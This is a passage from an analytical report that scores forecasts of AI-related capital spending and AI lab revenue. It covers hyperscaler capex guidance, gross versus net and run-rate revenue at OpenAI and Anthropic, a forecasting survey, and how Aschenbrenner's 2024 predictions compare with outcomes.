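Cautious guidance explains less of the error. During 2026, Alphabet raised its guidance from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, and Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion. But the increases during the year amount to about 0.10 for the three companies that gave guidance, and the analysts' error just before the guidance was four times as large. Guidance also rarely reaches beyond the coming year, so it cannot explain the errors at longer lead times. Guidance is also not always too low. In October, Microsoft cut its expected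 spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Rivalry between the companies is a plausible cause of their spending, but it is hard to test. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised "industry-leading levels of compute", a goal that rises whenever a competitor builds more. All four companies set spending records in 2025, but strong demand would produce the same pattern, and Amazon and Microsoft both report more demand than they can serve. Microsoft's behaviour fits either explanation. Late in 2024 it slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors to expect slower growth, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. Establishing that rivalry drives spending would require evidence that companies raised their budgets after a rival's announcement when their own orders had not changed.

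Rising component prices matter mainly for 2026. Amazon raised its guidance by $20 billion, all of it to cover more expensive memory chips. If memory also added 10% to the other three companies' spending, it would explain about 0.10 of the November 2025 consensus error of +0.33. The true share could be higher, because the January guidance may already have included some of the price rise. There is no comparable evidence of a price shock for the errors in 2024 and 2025.

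TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) suggests a much larger effect, estimating that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 68% figure is hard to believe because it would leave less than a third for processors, networking, buildings and power equipment together. Alphabet put about 35% of its technical infrastructure spending into data centres in the third quarter of 2026.

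### The same dollars, less computing

A capex forecast in dollars combines a quantity and a price. Suppose a forecaster expects a company to spend $100 billion on 1,000 identical computing clusters at $100 million each. The price rises to $125 million per cluster, and the company keeps to its budget and buys 800. The forecast is exactly right in dollars, but the company gets 20% less computing than the forecaster expected. The price error (+0.22 in natural logs) and the quantity error (−0.22) cancel out.

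If Amazon's extra $20 billion pays only for higher memory prices, its January guidance was too low in dollars but about right in the amount of equipment.

Forecasts for the server market suggest that spending is growing much faster than the number of servers shipped. In August 2026, TrendForce expected its nine companies' capex to grow by about 90% that year and worldwide AI server shipments to grow by only 31%. Capex per server shipped would therefore rise by about 45%. That rise would not be purely a price increase, because newer servers do more work, capex also pays for buildings, and the nine companies don't buy every AI server. 金融界's *机构：预估2027年CSP资本支出总额破1.5万亿美元 AI服务器量价齐升带动产值年增逾90%* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects the value of AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027, with both prices and volumes rising.

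Shortages can directly limit server shipments. DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026) found that worldwide shipments grew by less than expected in the second quarter of 2026, at 3.8%, because memory, processors and the base layers that chips sit on were scarce. Large American cloud companies still bought 11.6% more servers than in the previous quarter, while shipments fell by 5.6% for branded server makers, whose ordinary business customers were less willing to accept higher prices. DIGITIMES forecast that total shipments would grow by 2.8% in the third quarter. Fitzgerald's four companies raised their capex by 22% in that quarter.

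Which error matters depends on who is using the forecast. A lender needs to know the dollar amount, but an electricity supplier needs to know how many machines will draw power, and a cloud company can rent out only the computing it has installed. A forecaster can help all of them by giving a physical quantity alongside the dollar figure. In March 2026, Dell'Oro tied its $1 trillion forecast for the year to well over 10 million high-end AI chips. Once the year's figures are in, anyone can score the two numbers separately.

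## How is AI revenue counted, and how accurate have forecasts of it been?

Large listed companies have to report their capex, even if they don't separate out the AI part. No rule requires them to report AI revenue, so published totals for it vary far more, from $37 billion to almost $1.5 trillion for 2025. Dubach compares four of these totals, including one from the market research firm IDC.

| Source | Figure for 2025, $ billion | What it counts |
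|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 37 | What American businesses say they spent on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code |
| Dubach's vendor total | 100–135 | Disclosed sales of 68 AI vendors worldwide, without the chips that other vendors on the list resell |
| IDC | 307 | Worldwide business spending on AI software and services, with hardware sold as part of a package |
| Gartner | 1,478 | AI software, services and servers, plus the full price of any device with an AI feature |

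Most of the gap between the highest and lowest figures in the table has little to do with AI products. Devices make up $389 billion of Gartner's figure. A $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Another $268 billion is servers, which are mostly capex for the companies that buy them. IDC's figure is larger than the vendor total because it includes resellers' margins and consultants' fees for installing AI, which the AI vendors don't receive.

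Dubach also tries to derive each figure from the previous one by subtraction, with mixed success. The deductions listed between Gartner's figure and IDC's add up to about $1.09 trillion, some $80 billion less than the actual gap. The last step reaches Menlo's $37 billion from a total that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, although American businesses that pay those two labs surely counted the payments when Menlo asked. Dubach concedes that some of the agreement is coincidence.

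The vendor total has a different problem when used to score 2025 forecasts, because much of it is not 2025 revenue. It uses the latest run rates that companies had disclosed by May 2026, and counts Anthropic at $19 billion. Anthropic recognised nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), so a perfect forecast of that figure would look too low by a factor of about four.

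Revenue forecasts for named companies are easier to score, and most forecasts with known outcomes concern OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the lab founded by Elon Musk. Even for a single lab, the revenue figure can depend on the counting method.

### Gross and net revenue at OpenAI

In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. On 8 October the figure dropped to $50 billion, though OpenAI had not lost any sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that sales through cloud companies are counted differently in the two figures.

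When a customer buys an AI service through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic records the full payment as revenue, called gross revenue, and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the share it receives, called net revenue. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI's usual figure was $50 billion, and the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate it using Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two labs.

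Whether revenue is counted gross or net matters much less for Anthropic than for OpenAI. About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, which kept about 16% of that half, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story. Counting net would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, whereas counting gross raised OpenAI's by 40%.

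If partner sales explain the whole difference, OpenAI's partners must keep a much larger share of those sales than Anthropic's partners do. At a 16% cut, they would have to sell $125 billion of OpenAI's services a year to keep $20 billion. OpenAI's own share would then be $105 billion, twice its entire run rate. So one lab's ratio can't be used to convert the other lab's revenue from gross to net.

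A forecast of a lab's revenue can be scored only if it specifies gross or net revenue. For example, a forecast of a $60 billion September run rate for OpenAI would have been too low by 0.15 in log terms against the gross figure and too high by 0.18 against the net figure.

### Run rate and recognised revenue at Anthropic

Anthropic published both its recognised revenue and its run rate in autumn 2026, when it filed the documents for its share sale. Rijo (2026) gives its recognised revenue for the third quarter as $16.956 billion in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A week later, Anthropic added its run rate for 31 October. Ehsan (2026) calculated the September run rate from the same filings in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

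| Measure | $ billion a year | Sales it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter recognised revenue × 4 | 67.8 | July to September |
| Run rate at 30 September | about 71 | Mostly September |
| Run rate at 31 October | about 81 | Mostly October |

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. An extra $100 million of usage fees in those 28 days therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate.

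The first two rows of the table differ by only 5%, mainly because September was a better month than July. The run rate then rose 14% in October alone. Anthropic's run rate had already passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), so it rose by at most 9% over August and September. Extending the August and September pace for a year gives revenue growth of about 70%, while extending October's pace gives almost fivefold growth. Anthropic warns that holidays can move the figure, which may be why late summer looked slow.

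Recognised revenue is the better measure for scoring forecasts because it covers every day of the quarter and follows accounting rules, although the third-quarter accounts are unaudited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic has verified its run rate. The figure can also include money from customers Anthropic later finds to have broken its rules. Forecasts of run rate still have to be scored against run rate.

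### Press reports and the filing

The filing also provides a check on earlier press reports about Anthropic, and those on recognised revenue were close to the filed figures. In mid-October, people who had attended an investor meeting put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, according to Dina, and the filed figure was 1% higher.

Run rates are easier to misreport. A figure of $100 billion for Anthropic circulated before the filing, and KSL traces it to sources who told Reuters that Anthropic would reach that level by the end of the year. A claim that Anthropic had already passed $100 billion in September would be wrong, since the company reported a run rate of $81 billion for the end of October in its filing.

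The recognised revenue also rules out a $100 billion run rate in September. That rate means about $8.3 billion a month. If September had brought in that much, only $8.6 billion of the quarter's revenue would be left for July and August, or $4.3 billion a month. Their run rate would then be about $52 billion, well below the $65 billion that Anthropic had reportedly passed by the end of July. Anyone can do this check when a lab's quarterly revenue comes out, even if the lab never publishes a run rate.

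### Cloud companies' AI revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so nearly all their revenue counts as AI revenue. A cloud company also sells storage, databases and ordinary computing, and American accounting rules do not require it to report AI as a separate part of the business.

Microsoft's executives have put its AI run rate at $37 billion, which partly overlaps with OpenAI's (and matches Menlo's number only by coincidence). Amazon has also given a dollar figure, but it doesn't disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic, so Dubach had to assume the size of that overlap. Google had not given one for its cloud division's AI sales when Dubach made the count.

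Of the 68 vendors in Dubach's list, only four report AI revenue separately in their official filings. Three of them, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, sell chips. The fourth, CoreWeave, rents out computers and received 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold the capacity as part of its own AI services. The best-documented AI revenue therefore comes from supplying chips and computing capacity rather than from selling AI services to end users.

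Even with better disclosure, it would be unclear what to count as AI revenue. Suppose a cloud company adds an AI assistant to its $30 office software subscription and raises the price to $36. The AI revenue could be the $6 increase, or nothing for customers who never open the assistant, or some share of the whole $36 for customers who would otherwise have cancelled. It is similarly unclear whether to count what an AI lab pays the same company for ordinary storage. Cloud companies also fund some of the demand themselves. Amazon and Alphabet both invest in Anthropic, which spends part of what it raises on their computers. Ehsan doubts that anyone outside the companies can tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

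A change in disclosure can also look like growth. Dubach's strictest total, which includes only official filings and dollar figures given by executives, is $63.2 billion. If Google, Meta, Oracle and a few others started reporting their AI revenue in dollars, that total would rise to between $90 billion and $100 billion, even with no new customers.

Outsiders can only score a forecast of "Microsoft's AI revenue" against Microsoft's own figure, and Microsoft can change how it defines that figure. A forecast of its total cloud revenue is less interesting, but outsiders can trust the reported result.

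### The AI Digest survey

The best-documented revenue forecast of the AI boom comes from a survey that AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, opened in December 2024. It asked people to predict AI progress over the following year, including the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

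The survey had 421 respondents, of whom 317 answered the revenue question. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They were not representative of the public or of investors, since 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. This group was probably more likely than others to be too optimistic about AI revenue.

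Survey respondents were told that the three labs' revenue was running at $4.7 billion a year, and their median forecast was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, 90% higher than forecast (a log error of +0.64).

The same people forecast AI's technical abilities much more accurately. They expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 40%, and it reached 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine learning research, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast was 20 percentage points too low on one cybersecurity test and somewhat too high on a programming test. So their error on revenue didn't come from general scepticism about AI.

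The forecasters were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Of the 111 people who gave a valid 80% range for revenue, only 57.7% had a range that contained the outcome. On the other six questions that asked for ranges, that share was between 70% and 87%. But all 111 revenue ranges were tested against the same outcome, so one surprising year could explain most of the misses.

Part of the error may have come from respondents who answered too low because they thought the question asked for total revenue in 2025 rather than annualised revenue. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. A respondent who multiplied the $4.7 billion by an expected growth factor would also have given the same answer under either reading.

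### How much of the error came from the starting figure

The $4.7 billion was out of date, because the part for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put OpenAI at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion at the end of that year, or $6.4 billion together. With that correction, the error splits into a starting error and a growth error:

| Part of the error | Calculation | Log error |
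|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | ln(6.4 ÷ 4.7) | +0.31 |
| Growth | ln(4.75 ÷ 3.40) | +0.33 |
| Total | ln(30.4 ÷ 16) | +0.64 |

Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.75-fold. Nearly half of the log error came from the stale starting figure rather than from misjudging future growth. If respondents had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have forecast $21.8 billion.

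The split between the starting figure and growth is approximate. KSL puts OpenAI's 2024 run rate at $6 billion instead of $5.5 billion, which would raise the share of the error due to the starting figure to 60%. However, a respondent who noticed the August date might have meant 3.4-fold growth over sixteen months, or 2.5-fold a year, in which case the entire error was about growth. Many of the explanations did mention growth of two- to threefold a year. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

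The growth error also differed greatly between companies. OpenAI began 2026 with a run rate of about $20 billion, according to KSL. That was about 3.6 times Epoch AI's starting figure, close to the growth the median respondent expected for the three companies combined. Anthropic and xAI made up the remaining $10.4 billion of the total, having started from about $0.9 billion together. They accounted for about $7.3 billion of the $8.6 billion by which the corrected forecast would still have fallen short.

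This suggests that someone who thinks of the group as mainly OpenAI will apply OpenAI's growth rate to the total and miss a small company that grows more than tenfold.

The prediction website Metaculus hosted the same question as *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). The final community estimate there was $29.8 billion, an error of only 0.02, but the question stayed open until 31 December 2025, so its 13 forecasters could update their answers as the labs' revenue became public.

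### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and again asked about revenue. The survey closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so the forecasts will be at least eleven months old when the December figures come out.

A participant in the first survey published a separate forecast around the start of 2026. Its median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. The latest figures, about $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November and $81 billion for Anthropic at the end of October, total about $131 billion before adding xAI.

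The table compares this forecast and two others with the latest figures, in billions of dollars. None of the three forecasts has resolved. The second row is a simple benchmark that repeats the 4.75-fold growth of 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Latest figure | Provisional log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs' combined run rate, December 2026 (survey participant) | 110 | 131 without xAI | +0.17 |
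| The same, repeating 2025's growth | 144 | 131 without xAI | −0.10 |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of 2026 (sources cited by KSL) | 100 | 81 at 31 October | −0.21 |

The errors will probably shift upwards. To reach $100 billion by the end of December, Anthropic would have to grow by about 11% a month, slightly less than it grew in October. If it did, the combined figure would be at least $150 billion, the participant's error would be +0.31 or more, and the benchmark would be close to exact. If Anthropic instead grew at its August and September pace, it would finish the year at about $88 billion.

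The definition of revenue could change the result almost as much. The Metaculus question for 2025 asked about "publicly reported" revenue, without specifying gross or net. Under the same wording in 2026, whoever resolves the question could use either $50 billion or $70 billion for OpenAI's September run rate.

The benchmark's accuracy depends on the 2024 figure. A forecaster who still believed the $4.7 billion figure would have calculated growth of almost 6.5-fold for 2025 and projected $197 billion for 2026. The outdated figure, which made the survey's forecast too low, would have made the next year's benchmark much too high.

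Forecasts for later years are even further apart. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter from late October 2026, projected Anthropic's revenue for the next year in several ways. Every growth rate measured from the company's history gave at least $193 billion, while a continued slowdown like that of the third quarter gave about $82 billion. The lower figure already looks doubtful, because Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion two days after the newsletter appeared, so revenue of $82 billion would mean almost no further growth.

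Metaculus forecasters also estimated a 55% chance that OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI lab) or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, but the estimate is undated. Anthropic would reach $100 billion if its revenue in 2027 averaged 23% above October's level. The estimate may have been reasonable if forecasters made it before the spring of 2026, but too low if they made it later.

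### The labs' own projections

A lab's managers know its contracts and daily sales, so they should be able to forecast its revenue better than survey respondents can. Few of their projections become public, and fewer still can be compared with a result. The table gives the reported projections and results for OpenAI and Anthropic, in billions of dollars. Anthropic's second-quarter projection comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. OpenAI's November figures come from Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

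| Year | Lab | Quantity | Projection | Result | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | Run rate, end of year | | 5.5 to 6 | |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Recognised revenue, fourth quarter | | 0.197 | |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Run rate, end of year | | 20 | |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Recognised revenue, full year | | nearly 4.6 | |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Revenue, second quarter | | 6.7 | |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Run rate, end of November | about 62 | about 50 | −0.22 |
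| 2026 | Anthropic | Recognised revenue, first quarter | | 4.7 | |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Recognised revenue, second quarter | 10.9 | 11.6 | +0.06 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Recognised revenue, third quarter | | 17.0 | |
| 2028 | Anthropic | Revenue, full year | 190 to 200 | unresolved | |

The $62 billion is an inference from Forlini's report that OpenAI's run rate was about 20% below internal expectations. Those expectations were in line with OpenAI's 2025 growth, which, if repeated from January, would have produced a run rate of $60 billion to $65 billion by the end of November. But the run rate was about the same in November as in September, so OpenAI may reach the expected level late or not at all.

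OpenAI's shortfall may reflect high targets more than poor forecasting. Companies often set sales targets above the figure they consider most likely, and the word "expectations" could refer to either. OpenAI also declined to explain how it calculates its run rate. The shortfall still matters to anyone who planned on the higher figure, including lenders who rely on OpenAI to pay for the computing it has ordered.

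Anthropic's second-quarter projection was nearly right, but it was easier than a full-quarter forecast because it was public by about the start of June, when two of the quarter's three months were over. The $0.7 billion difference between projected and actual revenue may therefore have come largely from June. If all of it did, and Anthropic had expected about $4.5 billion for that month, the log error for June alone would be 0.14.

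The projection for 2028 implies that revenue growth will slow sharply. Revenue would have to grow about 75% a year to get from the third quarter's annual rate of $67.8 billion to $195 billion in 2028, whereas third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. Anthropic also warns investors that its run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). It did so in about half that time. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic recognised $11.6 billion in revenue and OpenAI reported $6.7 billion. Anthropic still leads if both labs are counted gross, because raising OpenAI's figure by 40%, as in September, gives only $9.4 billion. It also leads if both are counted net. Amodei was right about the ranking, but he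 gave no probability or revenue figure from which to calculate an error.

### The direction of the errors

Capex forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were nearly all too low. Revenue forecasts have a shorter and less consistent record. Survey respondents' forecasts for 2025 were far too low, and one participant's forecast of $110 billion for 2026 is also likely to be too low. Anthropic's forecast for one quarter was slightly too low, and OpenAI's forecast for November 2026 was too high.

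Both labs had inside knowledge but erred in opposite directions, so that knowledge doesn't explain the direction of their errors. It may explain some of the size, although the lead times differ too much for a fair comparison. Incentives could also matter, because a company preparing to sell shares has good reason to publish a projection that it will beat. OpenAI's expectations, by contrast, were internal and became public only when it fell short.

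A forecast's accuracy depends more on which company it was about. Most of the survey's growth error came from Anthropic and xAI, while OpenAI grew about as fast as respondents expected the whole group to grow. In 2026, OpenAI's growth stalled. Forlini links this partly to the poor reception of its model GPT-6.2 and to competition, particularly from Anthropic for business customers. When customers move from one lab to another, a forecaster who predicted their combined spending exactly will still overestimate the first lab's revenue and underestimate the second's. A combined forecast should therefore usually be more accurate than separate ones, but it is of little use to someone who has lent to only one lab.

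Forecast accuracy also depends on timing, though this is hard to separate from the choice of company. The 2025 survey came just before growth sped up. Anthropic's run rate then rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Growth later slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). A forecast based on the spring figures could easily be too high for the autumn, even though forecasts made a year earlier were much too low.

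One resolved survey question and two resolved company projections are too few to reliably estimate the bias in AI revenue forecasts. Correcting for the survey's error would have made OpenAI's November outlook less accurate. The survey had been too low by 90%, and raising the outlook by that much would have given a run rate of almost $120 billion, more than twice the actual figure.

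## What does one forecaster's record on both show?

Financial analysts made most of the capex forecasts scored so far, while survey respondents and the labs themselves made the revenue forecasts. Any difference in accuracy could therefore come from who made the forecasts rather than what they were forecasting. Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast both quantities in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, now runs a hedge fund that bets on AI infrastructure and power generation, according to Fortune. The essay's investment and revenue figures are in the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*.

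### Where the two figures came from

Aschenbrenner estimated that AI investment worldwide would be $100 billion to $200 billion in 2024. Nvidia's data centre sales were about to reach $25 billion a quarter, and close to half the cost of a data centre goes on things other than chips. He then extended the estimate, writing that his "best guess" was growth of "let's say 2x/year". His table gives these figures:

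| Year | World AI investment |
|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion |

Doubling $150 billion twice gives $600 billion, so the 2026 figure is slightly lower than his own rule implies.

For revenue, Aschenbrenner started from reports that OpenAI's run rate had doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He expected that pace to bring it to about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. He wrote that "very naively extrapolating" the doubling suggested a "big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI in mid-2026.

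Starting from $2 billion in February 2024, the doubling gives about $50 billion at the end of June 2026 and reaches $100 billion only in December. Aschenbrenner rounded up along the way, which doubled his mid-2026 forecast to $100 billion.

The extrapolation also used the growth rate of OpenAI, a young company, to support the $100 billion figure for a company like Microsoft. Aschenbrenner argued separately that Microsoft could get there. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers, and he asked whether a third of them might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year. By July 2026, Microsoft had sold a little over 30 million paid seats for its AI add-on, Microsoft 365 Copilot (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). Even at $100 a month, those seats would bring in only about $36 billion a year.

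### Was the revenue figure a prediction?

Aschenbrenner uses the revenue figure mainly to support his spending forecast. It appears in the part of the chapter on whether investment on this scale is possible, and he introduces it by arguing that companies will invest heavily if they expect the returns to justify it. He is also more cautious about revenue than about investment. He supports his investment figures with a forecast by the chip maker AMD, which implies more than $700 billion of AI spending by 2027. He offers no similar check on his revenue extrapolation, and he warns in a footnote that companies might need a lot of time to fit early AI models into their work.

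It still seems fair to grade the revenue figure, because it has an amount, a date and a type of company. Aschenbrenner also repeated it in the chapter's opening summary, as "plausibly hitting a $100B annual run rate for companies like Google or Microsoft". But "plausibly" could mean a 30% chance or a 70% chance, so a miss is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a miss on his best guess would be. The summary also gives the date only as "~2026". If that means any time that year, the deadline is the end of December and every delay calculated below is six months shorter.

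### Earlier assessments

Nathan Delisle audited the essay in June 2025 by calculating where its trend lines should have been after one year and comparing the results with public data. The essay's doubling trend put investment at about $300 billion in 2025. Delisle compared this with the roughly $320 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend. Not all of that was for AI, but Delisle thought that spending by Tesla, ByteDance, xAI and national laboratories would probably make up the difference, and concluded that investment was on track. The four companies ended up spending $416 billion that year, more than they had planned.

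Delisle found that revenue was several months behind Aschenbrenner's forecast. The audit counted the first milestone, $10 billion by early 2025, as met because Microsoft had announced an AI run rate of $13 billion in January. But Aschenbrenner had extrapolated OpenAI's growth, and OpenAI didn't reach $10 billion until June. Delisle's next milestone was $20 billion to $40 billion by December 2025, and OpenAI reached the low end of that range with about $20 billion.

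Jamie Harris used AI for most of the work in *How did Leopold do?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude checked the main claims in Aschenbrenner's essay against the evidence available in March 2026, and Google's Gemini then criticised the results in two rounds. The evaluation found investment ahead of the forecast and revenue behind it, at $60 billion at best. Harris at first called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss", but softened the wording after a commenter objected that being off by less than a factor of two "doesn't seem that bad", especially with three months still to go.

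If $60 billion was the right figure, the commenter had a good point. Revenue that doubles every six months would grow from $60 billion to $100 billion in about four and a half months, so it would have reached $100 billion only about six weeks late. But no single company had announced AI revenue close to $60 billion. In April, Microsoft put its AI run rate at $37 billion, and $100 billion is 2.7 times that. Another commenter put Anthropic at about $20 billion. The objection is sound as a rule for grading, but the $60 billion figure was probably too high.

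*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) followed in June. It discloses that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text, and it draws partly on Delisle's and Harris's work, so it is not a fully independent check. It grades eight predictions as on track, wrong, open or pending. Capex is graded "On track (exceeded)", without a dollar figure. Revenue is not among the eight, so the total of three on track and one wrong excludes it, though the text mentions that revenue is "tracking meaningfully behind". The revenue figures were also out of date, putting Anthropic at $19 billion to $20 billion when the company had already reached $47 billion in late May.

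The scorecard lists in advance what evidence would change several of its grades, which is good practice, but it has no such test for capex. A reader can't tell how far investment would have to rise above $500 billion before "exceeded" counted as an error.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which covers evidence up to 21 May 2026, found that most of Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure predictions had come true or had support, while most of his political ones had not. Some of that support is weak. For example, the paper credits him for citing AMD's forecast of a $400 billion chip market in 2027 because AMD later reaffirmed it. The reaffirmation shows only that AMD still held the forecast, which can't be tested against the outcome until 2027 is over.

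### The investment forecast in December 2026

Any grade for 2026 is provisional because the year is not over. It also depends on how much capex counts as AI investment, and companies don't disclose that amount. The table compares the $500 billion forecast with several possible outcomes, using the capex figures discussed earlier. The last column assumes spending grows 75% a year, about the rate the largest companies plan for 2026.

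| What counts as AI investment in 2026 | $ billion | Log error | Months early (+) or late (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 400 | −0.22 | −5 |
| Hyperscaler capex above its 2022 level | 635 | +0.24 | +5 |
| Goldman Sachs's worldwide baseline, built up from chip sales | 765 | +0.43 | +9 |
| All the capex of the same five companies | 800 | +0.47 | +10 |
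| Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI investment worldwide | 1,000 | +0.69 | +15 |

The two Goldman Sachs figures match the forecast's scope most closely, because Aschenbrenner was forecasting AI investment for the whole world. By those figures, his forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2, and investment reached $500 billion about 9 to 15 months earlier than he forecast. His forecast could have been too high only if less than 63% of the five companies' capex was for AI and nobody else invested much, which seems unlikely. Many writers go to the other extreme and count all capex as AI capex. *Investing in the Singularity* (2026), for instance, does this with the $750 billion it forecasts the big hyperscalers will spend in 2026.

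The AI share matters even more for judging whether Aschenbrenner got the growth rate right. He expected investment to grow 3.3-fold from 2024 to 2026. The total capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft grew 2.9-fold, from $251 billion to about $730 billion. If all of that was for AI, he slightly overestimated growth, and his forecast was too low only because his 2024 figure was too low. But if only spending above the 2022 level counts as AI spending, hyperscalers' AI capex rose almost eightfold, from $82 billion to $635 billion, and he badly underestimated growth. Both calculations leave out smaller builders, which Aschenbrenner included. The available data aren't enough to tell which mistake he made.

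Some of the extra spending went on higher prices. Huamani reports that Microsoft's 2026 guidance of $190 billion included about $25 billion for more expensive components. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon added $20 billion for the same reason. Removing that $45 billion would lower the log errors on the Goldman Sachs figures by only about 0.05, although other companies paid higher prices too. An accounting change also lowered Microsoft's guidance to about $175 billion in July, but its plans stayed the same.

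Aschenbrenner still did much better than financial analysts. Three months after the essay appeared, the analysts' consensus forecast for the 2026 capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft was too low, with a log error of 0.94.

### The revenue forecast in December 2026

Microsoft is the fairest test of the revenue forecast, because Aschenbrenner named it and it has published a figure for its AI sales. Its $37 billion run rate in April was 123% higher than a year earlier. If that growth continued, the run rate was about $45 billion by the end of June, a log error of −0.79 against the forecast of $100 billion. At the same growth rate, Microsoft would reach $100 billion in mid-2027, a year late. Google could be further ahead, but it had not published a comparable figure when Dubach counted AI vendors' revenue in May.

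The result changes completely if someone counts a different company's revenue, or adds companies together:

| Whose revenue | Run rate around mid-2026, $ billion | Log error | When it reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 to 41 | −1.24 to −0.89 | Unclear |
| Microsoft's AI sales | about 45 | −0.79 | 12 months late |
| Anthropic | about 55 | −0.60 | 6 to 9 months late |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | 84 to 96 | −0.17 to −0.04 | At most six weeks late |
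| All sales of Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure | 100 to 133 | 0 to +0.28 | On time or early |
| All sales of Amazon's cloud business, AWS | about 184 | +0.61 | At least nine months early |

The lab figures for mid-2026 are estimates. The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) reports growth of more than 70% since the start of July, which implies a gross run rate of about $41 billion at that point. If net revenue grew at the same rate, it started at about $29 billion. Anthropic's $55 billion lies between its run rates for late May and late July. The range of dates for Anthropic reaching $100 billion depends on whether it keeps growing as fast as it did in October or returns to its slower pace of August and September. OpenAI has no date for reaching $100 billion because its run rate stayed at about $50 billion from September to the end of November.

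The two labs' combined revenue run rate was almost exactly what Aschenbrenner predicted for one company. Anthropic passed $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI was above $40 billion by mid-August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). This suggests that he was roughly right about how much customers would pay for AI but wrong about how few companies would receive the money. That reading is generous, because he was arguing that AI would become the biggest source of revenue for America's largest corporations, and the two labs' combined sales don't show that.

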